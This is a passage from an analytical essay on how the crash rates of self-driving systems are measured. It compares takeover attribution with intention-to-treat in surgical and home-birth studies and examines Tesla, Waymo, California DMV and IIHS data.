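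These reports may be right about who was to blame. Elish's account applies to people with limited control, and a driver who can lift his foot off the accelerator has a good deal of control. The Xiaomi driver, who had at most three seconds between takeover and impact, fits the account better. Blame also doesn't always shift to the human. McGee paid a $1,000 fine and an undisclosed settlement, while the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

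Regulators still have good reason to use timing to decide which crashes a company must report. A company can read the time of a disengagement from a log within days, whereas finding a cause can take investigators a year or more. But the rule has to specify whether pressing the accelerator counts as a disengagement, or companies could report similar crashes differently. To establish the cause of the Katy crash, the NTSB will need to work out whether the software was still steering during those six seconds, why the driver kept pressing the accelerator, and whether the car could have detected that the road was about to end.

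## Intention-to-treat and the choice of comparison

Whether the driver or the software caused the crashes in Katy and Key Largo depends on what happened in the last minute of each drive. Medical researchers often avoid such questions by using intention-to-treat, which means they analyse every patient in the group they were first assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. A patient who is assigned a new drug and stops taking it after a week is still counted in the drug group a year later. The equivalent for an AI system is to count every crash on a trip that began with the system on, no matter who was driving at impact.

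### Keyhole operations that became open ones

Surgeons can remove a bowel cancer through one long incision (open surgery) or through a few small ones using a camera (keyhole surgery). A surgeon who runs into trouble during a keyhole operation can convert it to an open one, much as a driver can take over from a self-driving car.

*Short-term endpoints of conventional versus laparoscopic-assisted surgery in patients with colorectal cancer* (Guillou, Quirke, Thorpe and colleagues, 2005) reports on CLASICC, a British trial that randomly assigned 526 patients to keyhole surgery and 268 to open surgery. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 143 (29 percent) of the keyhole operations they carried out, but the analysis kept these patients in the keyhole group. In hospital, 21 patients in the keyhole group (4 percent) and 13 in the open-surgery group (5 percent) died. Chance could easily explain this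 difference.

The converted patients did much worse than the other keyhole patients. *The role of the robotic technique in minimally invasive surgery* (Bianchi, Luca and colleagues, 2013) gives the trial's death rates as 1 percent after completed keyhole operations and 9 percent after converted ones. Complication rates were 29 and 45 percent. Nine percent of the 143 converted patients is about 13 deaths, which is enough for a rough estimate of what CLASICC would have found under other rules.

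| Converted patients | Deaths, keyhole | Deaths, open |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the keyhole group | 21 of 526 (4.0%) | 13 of 268 (4.9%) |
| Left out | 8 of 383 (2.1%) | 13 of 268 (4.9%) |
| Move to the open group | 8 of 383 (2.1%) | 26 of 411 (6.3%) |

Moving the converted patients makes open surgery look three times as deadly as keyhole surgery. Leaving them out might seem more even-handed, but it still makes keyhole surgery look more than twice as safe. (The 383 include some patients who had no operation or whose records were incomplete, which may be why their death rate is above 1 percent.)

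Surgeons tend to convert the hardest keyhole cases to open surgery. *Does conversion affect short-term and oncologic outcomes after laparoscopy for colorectal cancer?* (Allaix, Degiuli and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 1,114 keyhole operations in Turin, 122 of which were converted. The most common reason was a locally advanced tumour. Only 7 percent of the converted patients had a tumour at the earliest stage of growth, compared with 35 percent of the others. After five years, 79 percent of the converted patients were alive, compared with 87 percent of the others, but conversion did not predict survival once the analysis allowed for how advanced the cancer was.

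Conversion may also cause harm itself. Bianchi and colleagues think that longer operations and the wide incision almost certainly contributed to the bad results in CLASICC. Intention-to-treat gives a valid comparison of the two groups whether conversion caused the harm or was only a sign of danger, because the harm is counted in the keyhole group either way. A takeover can likewise be a sign of danger, a cause of a crash, or both.

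The rule matters more when converted cases turn out worse. *The impact of conversion on the risk of major complication* covers 3,980 bowel operations in two European audits. Major complications followed 7.4 percent of completed keyhole operations, 9.7 percent of converted ones and 11.6 percent of planned open ones. Counting converted patients in the keyhole group gives rates of 7.7 percent for keyhole and 11.6 percent for open surgery. Counting them in the open group gives 7.4 and 11.2 percent, so the comparison barely changes.

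### Home births that ended in hospital

Studies of home birth face the same choice, because a woman whose labour goes badly at home usually ends up in hospital. *Perinatal and maternal outcomes by planned place of birth for healthy women* (Birthplace in England Collaborative Group, 2011) followed 64,538 women with low-risk pregnancies and grouped them by where they planned to give birth when their labour care began, even if they later moved elsewhere. Among women who had planned to give birth at home or in a midwife-led unit, 36 to 45 percent of those having their first baby transferred to a doctor-led obstetric unit, depending on the setting, as did 9 to 13 percent of those who had given birth before.

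For first births, the group found 9.3 serious adverse outcomes per 1,000 planned home births and 5.3 per 1,000 planned obstetric-unit births. These outcomes included stillbirths, early deaths and certain injuries to the baby. For later births, it found no significant difference.

Grouping the women by where they actually gave birth could have reversed the result for first births. Suppose 10,000 women plan a first birth at home and 10,000 plan one in an obstetric unit. At the study's rates, 93 births in the home group and 53 in the obstetric group would have a serious adverse outcome. If 4,000 of the home group transfer and their births are counted as hospital births, home birth will look safer when more than 53 percent of the 93 adverse outcomes are among those 4,000 women. If 70 are, the rates would be 3.8 per 1,000 at home and 8.8 in hospital.

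American records have this flaw. *Neonatal Mortality of Planned Home Birth in the United States* warns that its figures probably understate deaths in planned home births, because the national data count a baby as a hospital birth if the mother transferred. The birth certificate doesn't record that a hospital birth began as a home birth, so researchers cannot count these babies in the home-birth group.

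### Counting whole trips

In the invented fleet, people drove 10 million miles by hand and had 20 crashes, not counting the 15 that came soon after a takeover. Suppose 1 million of those miles were on trips that began with the system on. Drivers switched it off early because a hard stretch lay ahead, such as roadworks or a crowded town centre, and they had 8 of the 20 crashes there. These crashes happened minutes after the system went off, too late for any attribution window to include them.

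| | Trips begun with the system | Trips driven by hand throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 11 million | 9 million |
| Crashes | 33 | 12 |
| Crashes per million miles | 3.0 | 1.33 |

The 33 crashes are the 10 with the system on, the 15 soon after a takeover and the 8 on the hard stretches. Trips that began with the system on now have 2.25 times the crash rate of manual trips, compared with 1.25 times under the 30-second rule.

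Comparing whole trips is fair if the two sets of trips are alike, even though it counts crashes against the system on roads it never drove. The trips driven by hand throughout also include hard stretches, so the extra danger affects both sides equally. Comparing by miles favors the system. If the all-manual trips contained hard stretches in the same proportion and with the same risk, about 6.5 of their 12 crashes happened there. That leaves 5.5 crashes in 8.2 million ordinary miles, so people would crash 0.67 times per million miles on the kind of road the system was driving. An analyst would normally compare the system with a rate of 2.0, which is three times as high.

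The rule needs a precise starting point. The Birthplace study counted a woman in the group for her planned place of birth if a midwife attended her there for any length of time, so a transfer after ten minutes could not remove her from the home group. A trip should likewise join the system's group when the driver first switches the system on, and the count of miles should start then. A crash before that point counts as manual, so crediting the system with the earlier miles would add distance on which it could not have had a crash.

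### Limits of intention-to-treat

The rate of 3.0 measures what happens when people have the system and use it as they please. It is the right figure for an insurer or a regulator deciding whether to allow the product. It is a poor measure of the AI alone, because counting by trips also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented.

Low use also hides differences. Suppose a company offers its system to a random half of its customers. With the system on, they crash 1.0 times per million miles instead of 2.0, but they use it for only a tenth of their driving. All their driving together then has a rate of

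0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.9 crashes per million miles,

only 5 percent below that of the other customers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company would need about 3 billion miles in each group, or a quarter of a million drivers for a year. If customers used the system all the time, 25 million miles and about 2,000 drivers would be enough. Dilution makes a harmful system equally hard to detect, so a trial that finds no difference is weak evidence of safety if few people used the system. Use can be very low: Koopman calculates that the American cars equipped with Full Self-Driving had covered at most about 2,200 miles each with it on.

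The most serious limit concerns how cases enter their groups. CLASICC assigned patients at random, so its two groups differed at the start only by chance. In Birthplace, the women chose where they planned to give birth. Midwives noted a complicating condition at the start of labour in almost 20 percent of the women who had planned an obstetric-unit birth, but in at most 7 percent of women in the other settings, so the home group began with easier cases. When the researchers compared only first-time mothers without such conditions, the odds of a serious adverse outcome were 2.8 times as high for planned home births, compared with 1.75 times when mothers with these conditions were included. *Maternal and Peri/Neonatal Mortality and Morbidity in Midwife‐Assisted Low‐Risk Birth Outside Hospital*, a newer review of five cohort studies, estimates that the odds of the baby dying are 1.7 times as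 high for births outside hospital.

*Planned home compared with planned hospital births* analyses 679,952 low-risk women in the Netherlands by their planned place of birth. The death rate among babies was lower for planned home births (0.15 percent against 0.18), but within the higher-risk groups it was higher for planned home births. Transferred women were kept in their original group, but the women who chose home birth still differed enough from those who chose hospital to reverse the raw comparison. Drivers also choose when to switch a system on, and counting by trips cannot correct for that choice.

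### Five ways to treat a takeover

Intention-to-treat is one of several defensible ways to handle a takeover. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug trials, uses the term "intercurrent event" for anything that happens after treatment begins and complicates the outcome. Stopping a drug is one example, and a takeover of an AI system would be another. The ICH's E9(R1) guideline (2020) describes five strategies for such events. ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, adds in its summary that the choice of strategy should guide which data researchers collect as well as how they analyse them.

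| Strategy | What it does with a takeover | Example for the invented fleet | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Carries on counting | Crashes on whole trips begun with the system | 3.0 |
| Hypothetical | Estimates the outcome without it | Crashes if nobody could take over | 10 |
| Composite | Counts it as a failure | Crashes with the system on plus all takeovers | 50 |
| While on treatment | Stops counting | Crashes with the system on at impact | 1.0 |
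| Principal stratum | Keeps only cases in which it would never happen | Crashes under old and new software, on trips where the driver would take over from neither | Unknown |

ICH connects the treatment policy strategy with intention-to-treat. Waymo's simulations of what its test cars would have done without the operator use the hypothetical strategy. Tesla's tests on fixed European routes use the composite strategy, since a test counts as failed if the safety driver had to step in. Tesla's five-second rule for crashes is close to the while-on-treatment strategy, with a short extension.

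The principal stratum strategy is the hardest to apply. An analyst would compare two versions of the software only on trips where the driver would have let either version carry on. This removes the distortion from drivers who trust one version more than the other. But each trip happens only once, with one version, so nobody can see what the driver would have done with the other. Identifying these trips therefore requires assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the result would leave out the trips on which the software most alarmed its driver.

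The biostatistician Thomas Fleming (2025) criticises the many drug trials that have proposed while-on-treatment, hypothetical or principal stratum strategies for their main outcome. Randomisation makes groups alike only at the start, and all three strategies use what happened afterwards. His objection is convincing when the question is whether to give people a drug or a car. But a company about to remove the driver needs to know the outcome without takeovers, so it cannot fully follow his advice. It has to accept a less secure estimate of the hypothetical rate, because a secure estimate of the supervised rate would answer a different question.

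### Tesla's collision figures for Europe

Tesla's European application, *Article 39*, compares miles rather than trips. Its data cover North America from January to October 2025, and Tesla spent several months checking them with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. A collision is major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. The manual miles below come from Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

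| Road | With the system | By hand | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 in 1,206 million miles | 2,430 in 11,409 million | 0.55 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 in 201 million | 1,153 in 2,511 million | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 162 in 423 million | 6,275 in 8,258 million | 0.50 |
| Local | 49 in 82 million | 2,810 in 2,812 million | 0.60 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these differences. Even on local roads, where the system had the fewest miles, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.79.

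Separating the roads was necessary because drivers use the system mostly where crashes are rare. Highways made up 63 percent of the system's miles and 46 percent of manual miles. The ratio is 0.39 with all roads combined, but it rises to 0.52 when the system's miles are weighted to match the mix of roads in the manual miles.

This effect was larger in Tesla's earlier reports on Autopilot. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) examined figures from 2018 to 2021 in which cars using Autopilot had a 43 percent lower crash rate than Teslas using only active safety features. About 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, which he treated as freeways, compared with 30 percent of the other miles. In a large study of everyday driving, crashes were about twice as frequent per mile off the freeway. The difference in roads alone would therefore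 have given Autopilot a 37 percent lower crash rate. After adjusting for road type, Goodall found that Autopilot's crash rate was only 10 percent lower.

Tesla's new figures make a better comparison, but roads of the same class also differ. Tesla acknowledges that its data do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that these could influence where drivers switch the system on. It describes the results as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Koopman expects drivers to use the system on easier miles. He mentions reports that the system switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. He adds that owners who pay for the system may be safer drivers or live where the roads are better.

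The cars may differ as well. All the system's miles come from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, but Tesla mentions limiting the manual group to such cars only for a separate study of lane changes. In that study, cars using the system on highways had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, while the same kind of car had 528 in 106 million when people drove it, a rate ratio of 0.01. Tesla does not explain how it classified lane changes that the driver took over halfway. If these counted as manual, the most dangerous ones moved from the system's group to the manual group, as the converted operations would have done in the last row of the CLASICC table.

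The choice of baseline changes the result even more than the mix of roads. On highways, the same 142 collisions give a ratio of 0.18 against Teslas too old to have active safety features, 0.55 against Teslas with these features driven by hand in North America, and 1.00 against the same kind of Teslas driven by hand in Europe. On local roads, the European comparison gives 0.96. Tesla presents the European comparison as evidence that the system is at least equivalent to manual driving, because it achieved the same rate on more dangerous North American roads. That reading is reasonable, but the figures also mean that people driving by hand had 45 percent fewer major highway collisions per mile in Europe than in North America, a difference as large as the system's whole advantage on highways. Differences in roads, traffic and drivers can evidently change the collision rate that much even when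 people do all the driving. It is unknown whether conditions differ that much between system miles and manual miles within North America.

Koopman makes a similar point about Tesla's November 2025 safety report. The report says that cars with the system on go 8.9 million miles per major highway collision, compared with 1.5 million for the average American car, which makes the system look almost six times as safe. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 5 million miles, and compared with them the system looks 1.8 times as safe. Tesla also partly estimated the American averages for each type of road, using the proportions of highway and other crashes in its own manually driven fleet.

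Tesla's own argument supports counting whole trips. Tesla says in its application that it would be a mistake to judge the system only by how it carries out manoeuvres, because the driver's ability to take over is part of the safety design. If so, a crash 10 seconds after a takeover is an outcome of that design, and so is a crash on a difficult stretch where the driver had taken over. Tesla counts both as manual driving in its figures.

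### How many crashes would have to move

A tipping-point calculation can show how much the five-second rule could matter. Let the system have c₁ collisions in M₁ miles and manual driving c₂ collisions in M₂ miles, and suppose a longer window moves x collisions from manual driving to the system. The rates become equal when

(c₁ + x) / M₁ = (c₂ − x) / M₂,

which gives

x = (c₁ + c₂) × M₁ / (M₁ + M₂) − c₁.

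The system's advantage disappears once its share of the collisions equals its share of the miles. On highways it drove 9.6 percent of the miles, and 9.6 percent of all 2,572 collisions is 246. The system already accounts for 142 of the 2,572, so attributing another 104 to it would erase the advantage.

| Road | Collisions that would have to move | Share of manual collisions | Increase in the system's collisions |
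|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 104 | 4.3% | 73% |
| Arterial | 59 | 5.1% | 203% |
| Urban collector | 151 | 2.4% | 93% |
| Local | 32 | 1.1% | 65% |

A small share of the manual collisions could change the result. On local roads, if about one in 88 manual collisions had happened between 5 and 30 seconds after the system went off, using NHTSA's window would erase the advantage. If half as many had, or 15 collisions, the difference would not be statistically significant.

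The last column is more reassuring for Tesla. The manual shares are small mainly because people drove so many more miles by hand. For the highway advantage to disappear, the longer window would have to include 73 percent more collisions than the five-second window did. In the invented fleet, going from 5 to 30 seconds raises the system's crashes from 19 to 25, or 32 percent, but that figure is not evidence about Teslas. These are only calculations, because Tesla has not published how many of its manual collisions came within 30 seconds of the system being on. It should be able to count them from the logs it used to apply the five-second rule.

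A longer window and easier miles could also erase the advantage together, even if neither would alone. Suppose the longer window raised the system's count of highway collisions by a third, from 142 to 189, and the ratio rose from 0.55 to 0.75. The remaining advantage would vanish if people driving by hand would crash 25 percent less often on the highway miles where drivers choose the system than on those where they don't. Without a longer window, that difference would have to be 45 percent.

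### Assigning the system at random

Random assignment would correct for drivers using the system on easier miles, even if those miles differ in ways nobody has measured. A manufacturer could offer the system to a random half of its customers and count all crashes in both halves. Low use would dilute the difference, but the analyst could partly undo this by dividing by the share of miles driven with the system. In the earlier example, the offer prevented 0.1 crashes per million miles and customers used the system for a tenth of their driving, so the system prevented 1.0 crash per million miles of use. This assumes that the offer affects safety only while the system is on, which would be false if drivers lost practice, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had, and then drove worse by hand. The division also doesn't reduce the number of miles the trial needs.

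Randomising individual trips would be more efficient. When a driver asks for the system, the car could occasionally refuse at random, and the analyst would compare refused trips with granted ones, counting everything that happened from the request to the end of the trip. In both groups, the driver would have wanted the system, and the roads and weather would be the same. Drivers would find the refusals irritating, and a company that believes its system prevents crashes might object to withholding it, although researchers withhold promising drugs from half the patients in a trial to learn whether the drugs work.

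A large fleet could drive enough miles for such a trial. If the true ratio for major highway collisions were 0.55 and the manual rate were the one Tesla reports, about 290 million highway miles in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Together, the two groups would need less than half the highway miles that Tesla's customers drove with the system in those ten months of 2025.

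## Counting takeovers and estimating what they prevented

Even a randomised trial would leave out the crashes that drivers prevent. Apart from the bounds and weights described earlier, the ways to account for these crashes are to count takeovers as failures, simulate what would have happened without each takeover, or run the system with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Disengagement reports

California officially counted takeovers as failures, which is the composite strategy in ICH's list. Companies testing automated cars there had to report their disengagements every year. In February 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles released a set of these reports covering more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

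The count depends on what a company regards as a disengagement. The regulation behind the reports, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, covered failures of the technology and cases in which the test driver had to take immediate control for safety. Companies had to decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. In *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, the blogger Brad Templeton describes how Apple reported every type of disengagement for half a year, including ordinary software warnings. Apple then reported only significant ones, and its numbers looked much better.

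Waymo's figures vary even more with the definition of a disengagement. For the two years to November 2019, it reported to California a rate of 83 disengagements per million miles. In Phoenix, Schwall and colleagues counted every disengagement, whatever the reason. Their simulations ended in contact 29 times, less than 0.1 percent of the total, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or about 4,800 per million. That is more than fifty times the California rate. Driving conditions differed between the two places, but the definition probably accounts for most of the gap.

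Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. Some takeovers are false alarms, for example when a driver doubts that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or finds the ride uncomfortable. The count also leaves out dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver detects and that end harmlessly by luck.

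If these errors stayed constant, a regulator could still use the rate to follow a company's progress. But Zhao and colleagues point out that supervision changes along with the software, because drivers are likely to trust a better car more and watch it less closely.

Suppose drivers in the invented fleet make 200 precautionary takeovers instead of 400 and respond to 70 of the 100 dangerous errors instead of 90. Takeovers fall from 49 to 27 per million miles, which looks like a big improvement. But crashes with the system engaged triple, from 1.0 to 3.0 per million miles, even though the software is the same. A company could deliberately lower its disengagement rate this way by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

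Disengagements can trend downward over the long term even if some updates make the car worse, so a steady decline is not reliable evidence of safety either. Zhao and colleagues had previously used statistical models of software reliability to forecast Waymo's disengagements from 51 months of data, and they consider such forecasts useful for planning tests. But safety depends on the latest version, and a forecast based on earlier versions cannot show that the newest update has broken something until failures begin. The researchers do accept that many disengagements are near misses, which help engineers find faults before anyone is hurt.

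### California's new rules

In April 2026 California adopted new rules that require companies to report system failures, hard braking, mileage, and occasions when a car becomes immobilised (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in. The exact duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the car needs a driver, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

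The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had also warned that companies would waste effort reporting routine events. A company must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably.

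If companies could sort their takeovers perfectly, a rule like this might work well. The invented fleet would report the 90 takeovers that followed dangerous errors and leave out the 400 precautionary ones. Adding the 10 crashes with no takeover would give 100 errors, or 10 per million miles, the correct rate for the AI alone. But to sort its takeovers, a company has to know what would have happened without each one, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

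The new category may also be too narrow. Software can misjudge a gap in traffic while every component is working as designed, and a company could argue that this is not a malfunction. The old regulation would have counted a takeover in that situation if safety required it. The California DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine one, but the regulation's text was narrower.

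Regulators need good data on takeovers because crashes are so rare during testing. Under the new rules, a company must drive a light vehicle at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one. At the manual rate of 2.0 crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 0.1 crashes over that distance. Even the invented fleet's AI, which is five times as dangerous, would more likely than not finish without making a dangerous error.

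### Zero safety-critical events and 2,267 failed tests

Tesla's fixed-route tests in Europe count only takeovers that the safety driver considered necessary. Between June and November 2025, trained drivers completed 611 drives in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Each traffic light, crossing or roundabout on a route is a separate test. The car fails a test if the driver has to take over to keep it safe or to stop it from breaking a traffic law.

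Tesla reports zero safety-critical events. Its results add up to 2,267 failures in 233,021 tests, a pass rate of 99.0 percent. The rate was 100 percent for yielding to trams, 97.5 percent at traffic lights and 92.9 percent at stop signs.

These figures are compatible. The car had no safety-critical events with a trained driver who took over when necessary, and the failures are the occasions when it apparently needed that driver. The table of results does not separate takeovers that prevented a collision from those that, for example, kept the car out of a bus lane.

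That distinction could change the conclusion. If every drive covered its full route, the cars travelled about 14,200 miles. If one of the 2,267 failures would have ended in a crash without the driver, the AI alone would have had about 70 crashes per million miles, or 35 times the manual rate in the invented fleet. People would probably also crash more than usual on these routes, which Tesla designed to be difficult. But 14,200 miles without a crash is very weak evidence in the system's favour, since people driving at the manual rate would average only 0.03 crashes over that distance.

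The number of failures also doesn't exactly match the number of takeovers. Tesla ignores takeovers outside its predefined tests, and a single takeover at a junction could count as a failure in both the traffic-light and crossing tests. Repeated drives encounter the same problems. On one city's route in daylight, the car failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, and those 58 failures were more than half of the bus-lane failures across all six cities. Tesla's confidence intervals treat each test as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

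### Judging takeovers one at a time

In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (2026), Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues in Munich fitted a Volkswagen van with an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and sent it around a suburban route 26 times. There were 30 takeovers in 236 km, or one every 8 km. An expert then reviewed the recordings and classified each takeover by its cause and by how serious the situation was.

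| Reason for the takeover | Number |
|---|---|
| System lost track of an object | 8 |
| System reacted too late to a vehicle hidden from view | 2 |
| Connection to the steering failed during a turn | 2 |
| Estimate of the van's position drifted by about 2 metres | 1 |
| System misread a red light | 3 |
| Van was stuck | 8 |
| Driver was overcautious | 6 |

The 13 takeovers in the first four rows are the most likely to have prevented a crash. In one of them, the system lost track of a bus directly ahead and the van accelerated toward it. The van might have recovered by itself in some of the 13 cases, so the total of 30 takeovers overstates the danger by at least a factor of two. But even 13 takeovers in 236 km is one every 18 km, so this prototype was far from ready to drive alone.

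A pass rate means little outside its own test. The Munich van, a research prototype, passed 98.7 percent of its traffic lights without a takeover, compared with 97.5 percent for Tesla, whose product has driven billions of miles. The two figures come from different lights and from different drivers deciding when to intervene, so they don't show that the van handles traffic lights better.

Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that their severity ratings are subjective. They suggest asking drivers immediately after a takeover why they intervened, because the recordings do not contain their reasons.

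Even a confirmed error does not show that a takeover prevented harm. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 people who were learning to drive cars remotely in Las Vegas for the company Vay. A safety driver sat in each car and took over when the trainee made a mistake, so the driver was supervising a human rather than an AI. The trainees drove 14,292 km, and the analysis covers 183 takeovers, about one every 78 km, excluding those caused by technical faults or other road users. Hans and Adamy could watch video of every case and identify the mistake, such as braking too late for a stop sign or drifting out of the lane, but they say they cannot tell whether the mistakes would have led to dangerous situations.

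The takeover rate fell sharply over the trainees' first 400 km and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy interpret this as a learning curve, which is plausible because the trainees were new to the equipment. The safety drivers may also have become less inclined to take over as they gained confidence in the trainees, and a count of takeovers cannot separate the two effects.

### Replaying the scene without the takeover

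A simulation can replace some of this personal judgement with explicit assumptions. Waymo's study of its 2019 test drives in Phoenix is an early example, and Schwall and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail for readers to see what each step assumes.

1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, together with its sensor data, and let the driving software continue. This assumes that the software behaves in the simulator as it would on the road and that the recording contains everything relevant.
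2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. This assumes that the other road users would have moved exactly as they did after the takeover.
3. If there is an overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. This assumes that the person in the scene would have reacted like the model, which Waymo calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions.
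4. If the simulated car still makes contact, they estimate the severity from what it hits, the speed and the angle. This assumes that the pattern of injuries in national crash databases also applies to these contacts.

The first assumption fails if the sensors missed the hazard that made the operator take over. The simulated car then drives through what appears to be empty space, and the replay shows no contact.

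The results also depend on the software version. Waymo used the version that was driving at the time of each takeover. A newer version might have avoided more of the contacts, but partly because engineers had used these same takeovers to improve it, so Schwall and colleagues warn that such a result could be misleading. The drawback of using the original version is that the results describe the software of 2019.

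Modelling other people's reactions prevents some obvious mistakes in the replay. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and drives on. In a replay without the takeover, the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind runs into it because it repeats its recorded motion, in which it never had to brake. A real driver would probably have braked, so modelling that reaction removes the false collision.

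However, Waymo used these models only when the second step had already found an overlap, so they could remove contacts but not add any. Suppose an operator brakes and another driver, seeing this, speeds up and crosses in front. In the replay, the other car still speeds up and may get out of the way in time. Without the takeover, that driver might have kept the same speed and been hit.

Waymo's models also give only one reaction to each situation, whereas real people vary. For example, if the driver behind has to react within 1.2 seconds to avoid contact in each of 100 replays, a model with a fixed reaction time of 1.0 seconds predicts no contacts. If 30 percent of real drivers take longer than 1.2 seconds, the correct prediction is 30. With a limit of 0.9 seconds, the same model would predict 100 contacts, although some real drivers would have reacted in time.

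Even a small error rate in the replays matters because there are so many takeovers. If the replays wrongly ruled out contact in just one in 1,000 of the more than 29,000 disengagements, they missed at least 29 contacts, as many as they found.

### The crashes that operators prevented

Waymo's main count is 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. In two of the 29, a real contact also occurred after the takeover. The figures given earlier, 20 and 27, count those two as actual contacts.

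| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at turns and junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on or sideswipe, opposite direction | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car | 1 | 2 |

Takeovers changed both the number and the kinds of crashes on record. The replays suggest that a driverless car would have had about as many angled collisions as rear-end ones, but from the actual contacts alone, the main risk would appear to be other drivers running into the back of the car. This is probably because an operator can stop the car from turning into another vehicle's path but can do little about a vehicle approaching from behind.

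The replays also accounted for five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. According to Schwall and colleagues, all eight involved a traffic violation or another error by a human road user. But a driverless car has to deal with such errors too, and the software did not avoid the collision in the five simulated cases.

To validate the replays, researchers would have to remove the operator and see whether the predicted contacts occur. At the time, Waymo had a little data of this kind, from its first 65,000 driverless miles in Phoenix. At the simulated rate of 7.7 contacts per million miles, about half a contact would be expected over that distance, and there was one collision. That result is consistent with any rate from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles, so it is very weak evidence that the simulated rate is correct.

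### Driving with nobody to take over

Waymo's cars have since driven enough miles without operators to allow a much better estimate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, compares these driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Because nobody is at the wheel, no one in the car can take over and prevent a crash or cause it to be counted as a human driver's.

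The Waymo crashes come from Standing General Order reports and the human ones from police records. Companies had to report nearly any contact with another object, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted "maybe" as yes. They also excluded interstates and freeways from the human figures because the driverless cars did not use them in those years.

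| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Total | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. The mix of areas hardly affects this result, even though Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where people crash most often. If people had driven as many miles in each area as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

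The result depends much more on how the researchers classified the incidents. They started with 372 driverless Waymo incidents and judged 308 of them too minor for a police report. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But to erase Waymo's advantage, they would need to have misjudged about 128 of the 308, or 42 percent. Across all companies, only 16 percent of the incidents they judged too minor had any police involvement on record. An error that large therefore seems unlikely, although the 68 percent figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

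The areas don't fully match either. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Crash risk can vary a great deal even within a city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cites a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco. The fleet first drove in parts of the city with fewer crashes than average. After its commercial launch, it moved to denser areas, where the human crash rate was over 30 percent higher than in the county as a whole. If Waymo also drove on riskier streets than the average human in the comparison, its true advantage in San Francisco is larger than 35 percent.

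Teoh and colleagues found an even greater difference for injury crashes, which were 81 percent less frequent for Waymo. But 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars may benefit public safety, but they are not evidence that the software drives better.

The full set of 372 incidents also allows a rough check on Waymo's simulations. The actual rate was 7.4 per million miles, close to the 7.7 contacts that the replays implied for driverless operation and more than twice the 3.3 that Waymo's cars had with operators aboard. The match is encouraging for the method but could be a coincidence, because the later cars had newer software and drove in busier cities, and the two studies did not define a contact in exactly the same way.

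A better test would compare Waymo's cars with and without an operator over the same period. IIHS counted another 25 Waymo crashes outside driverless operation that a person might have reported. The count includes any crash in which an operator took over to avoid an imminent collision, because IIHS classified such cases as automated driving. This avoids the problem of reassigned failures, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from the 25 crashes because Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage.

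### Remote assistance

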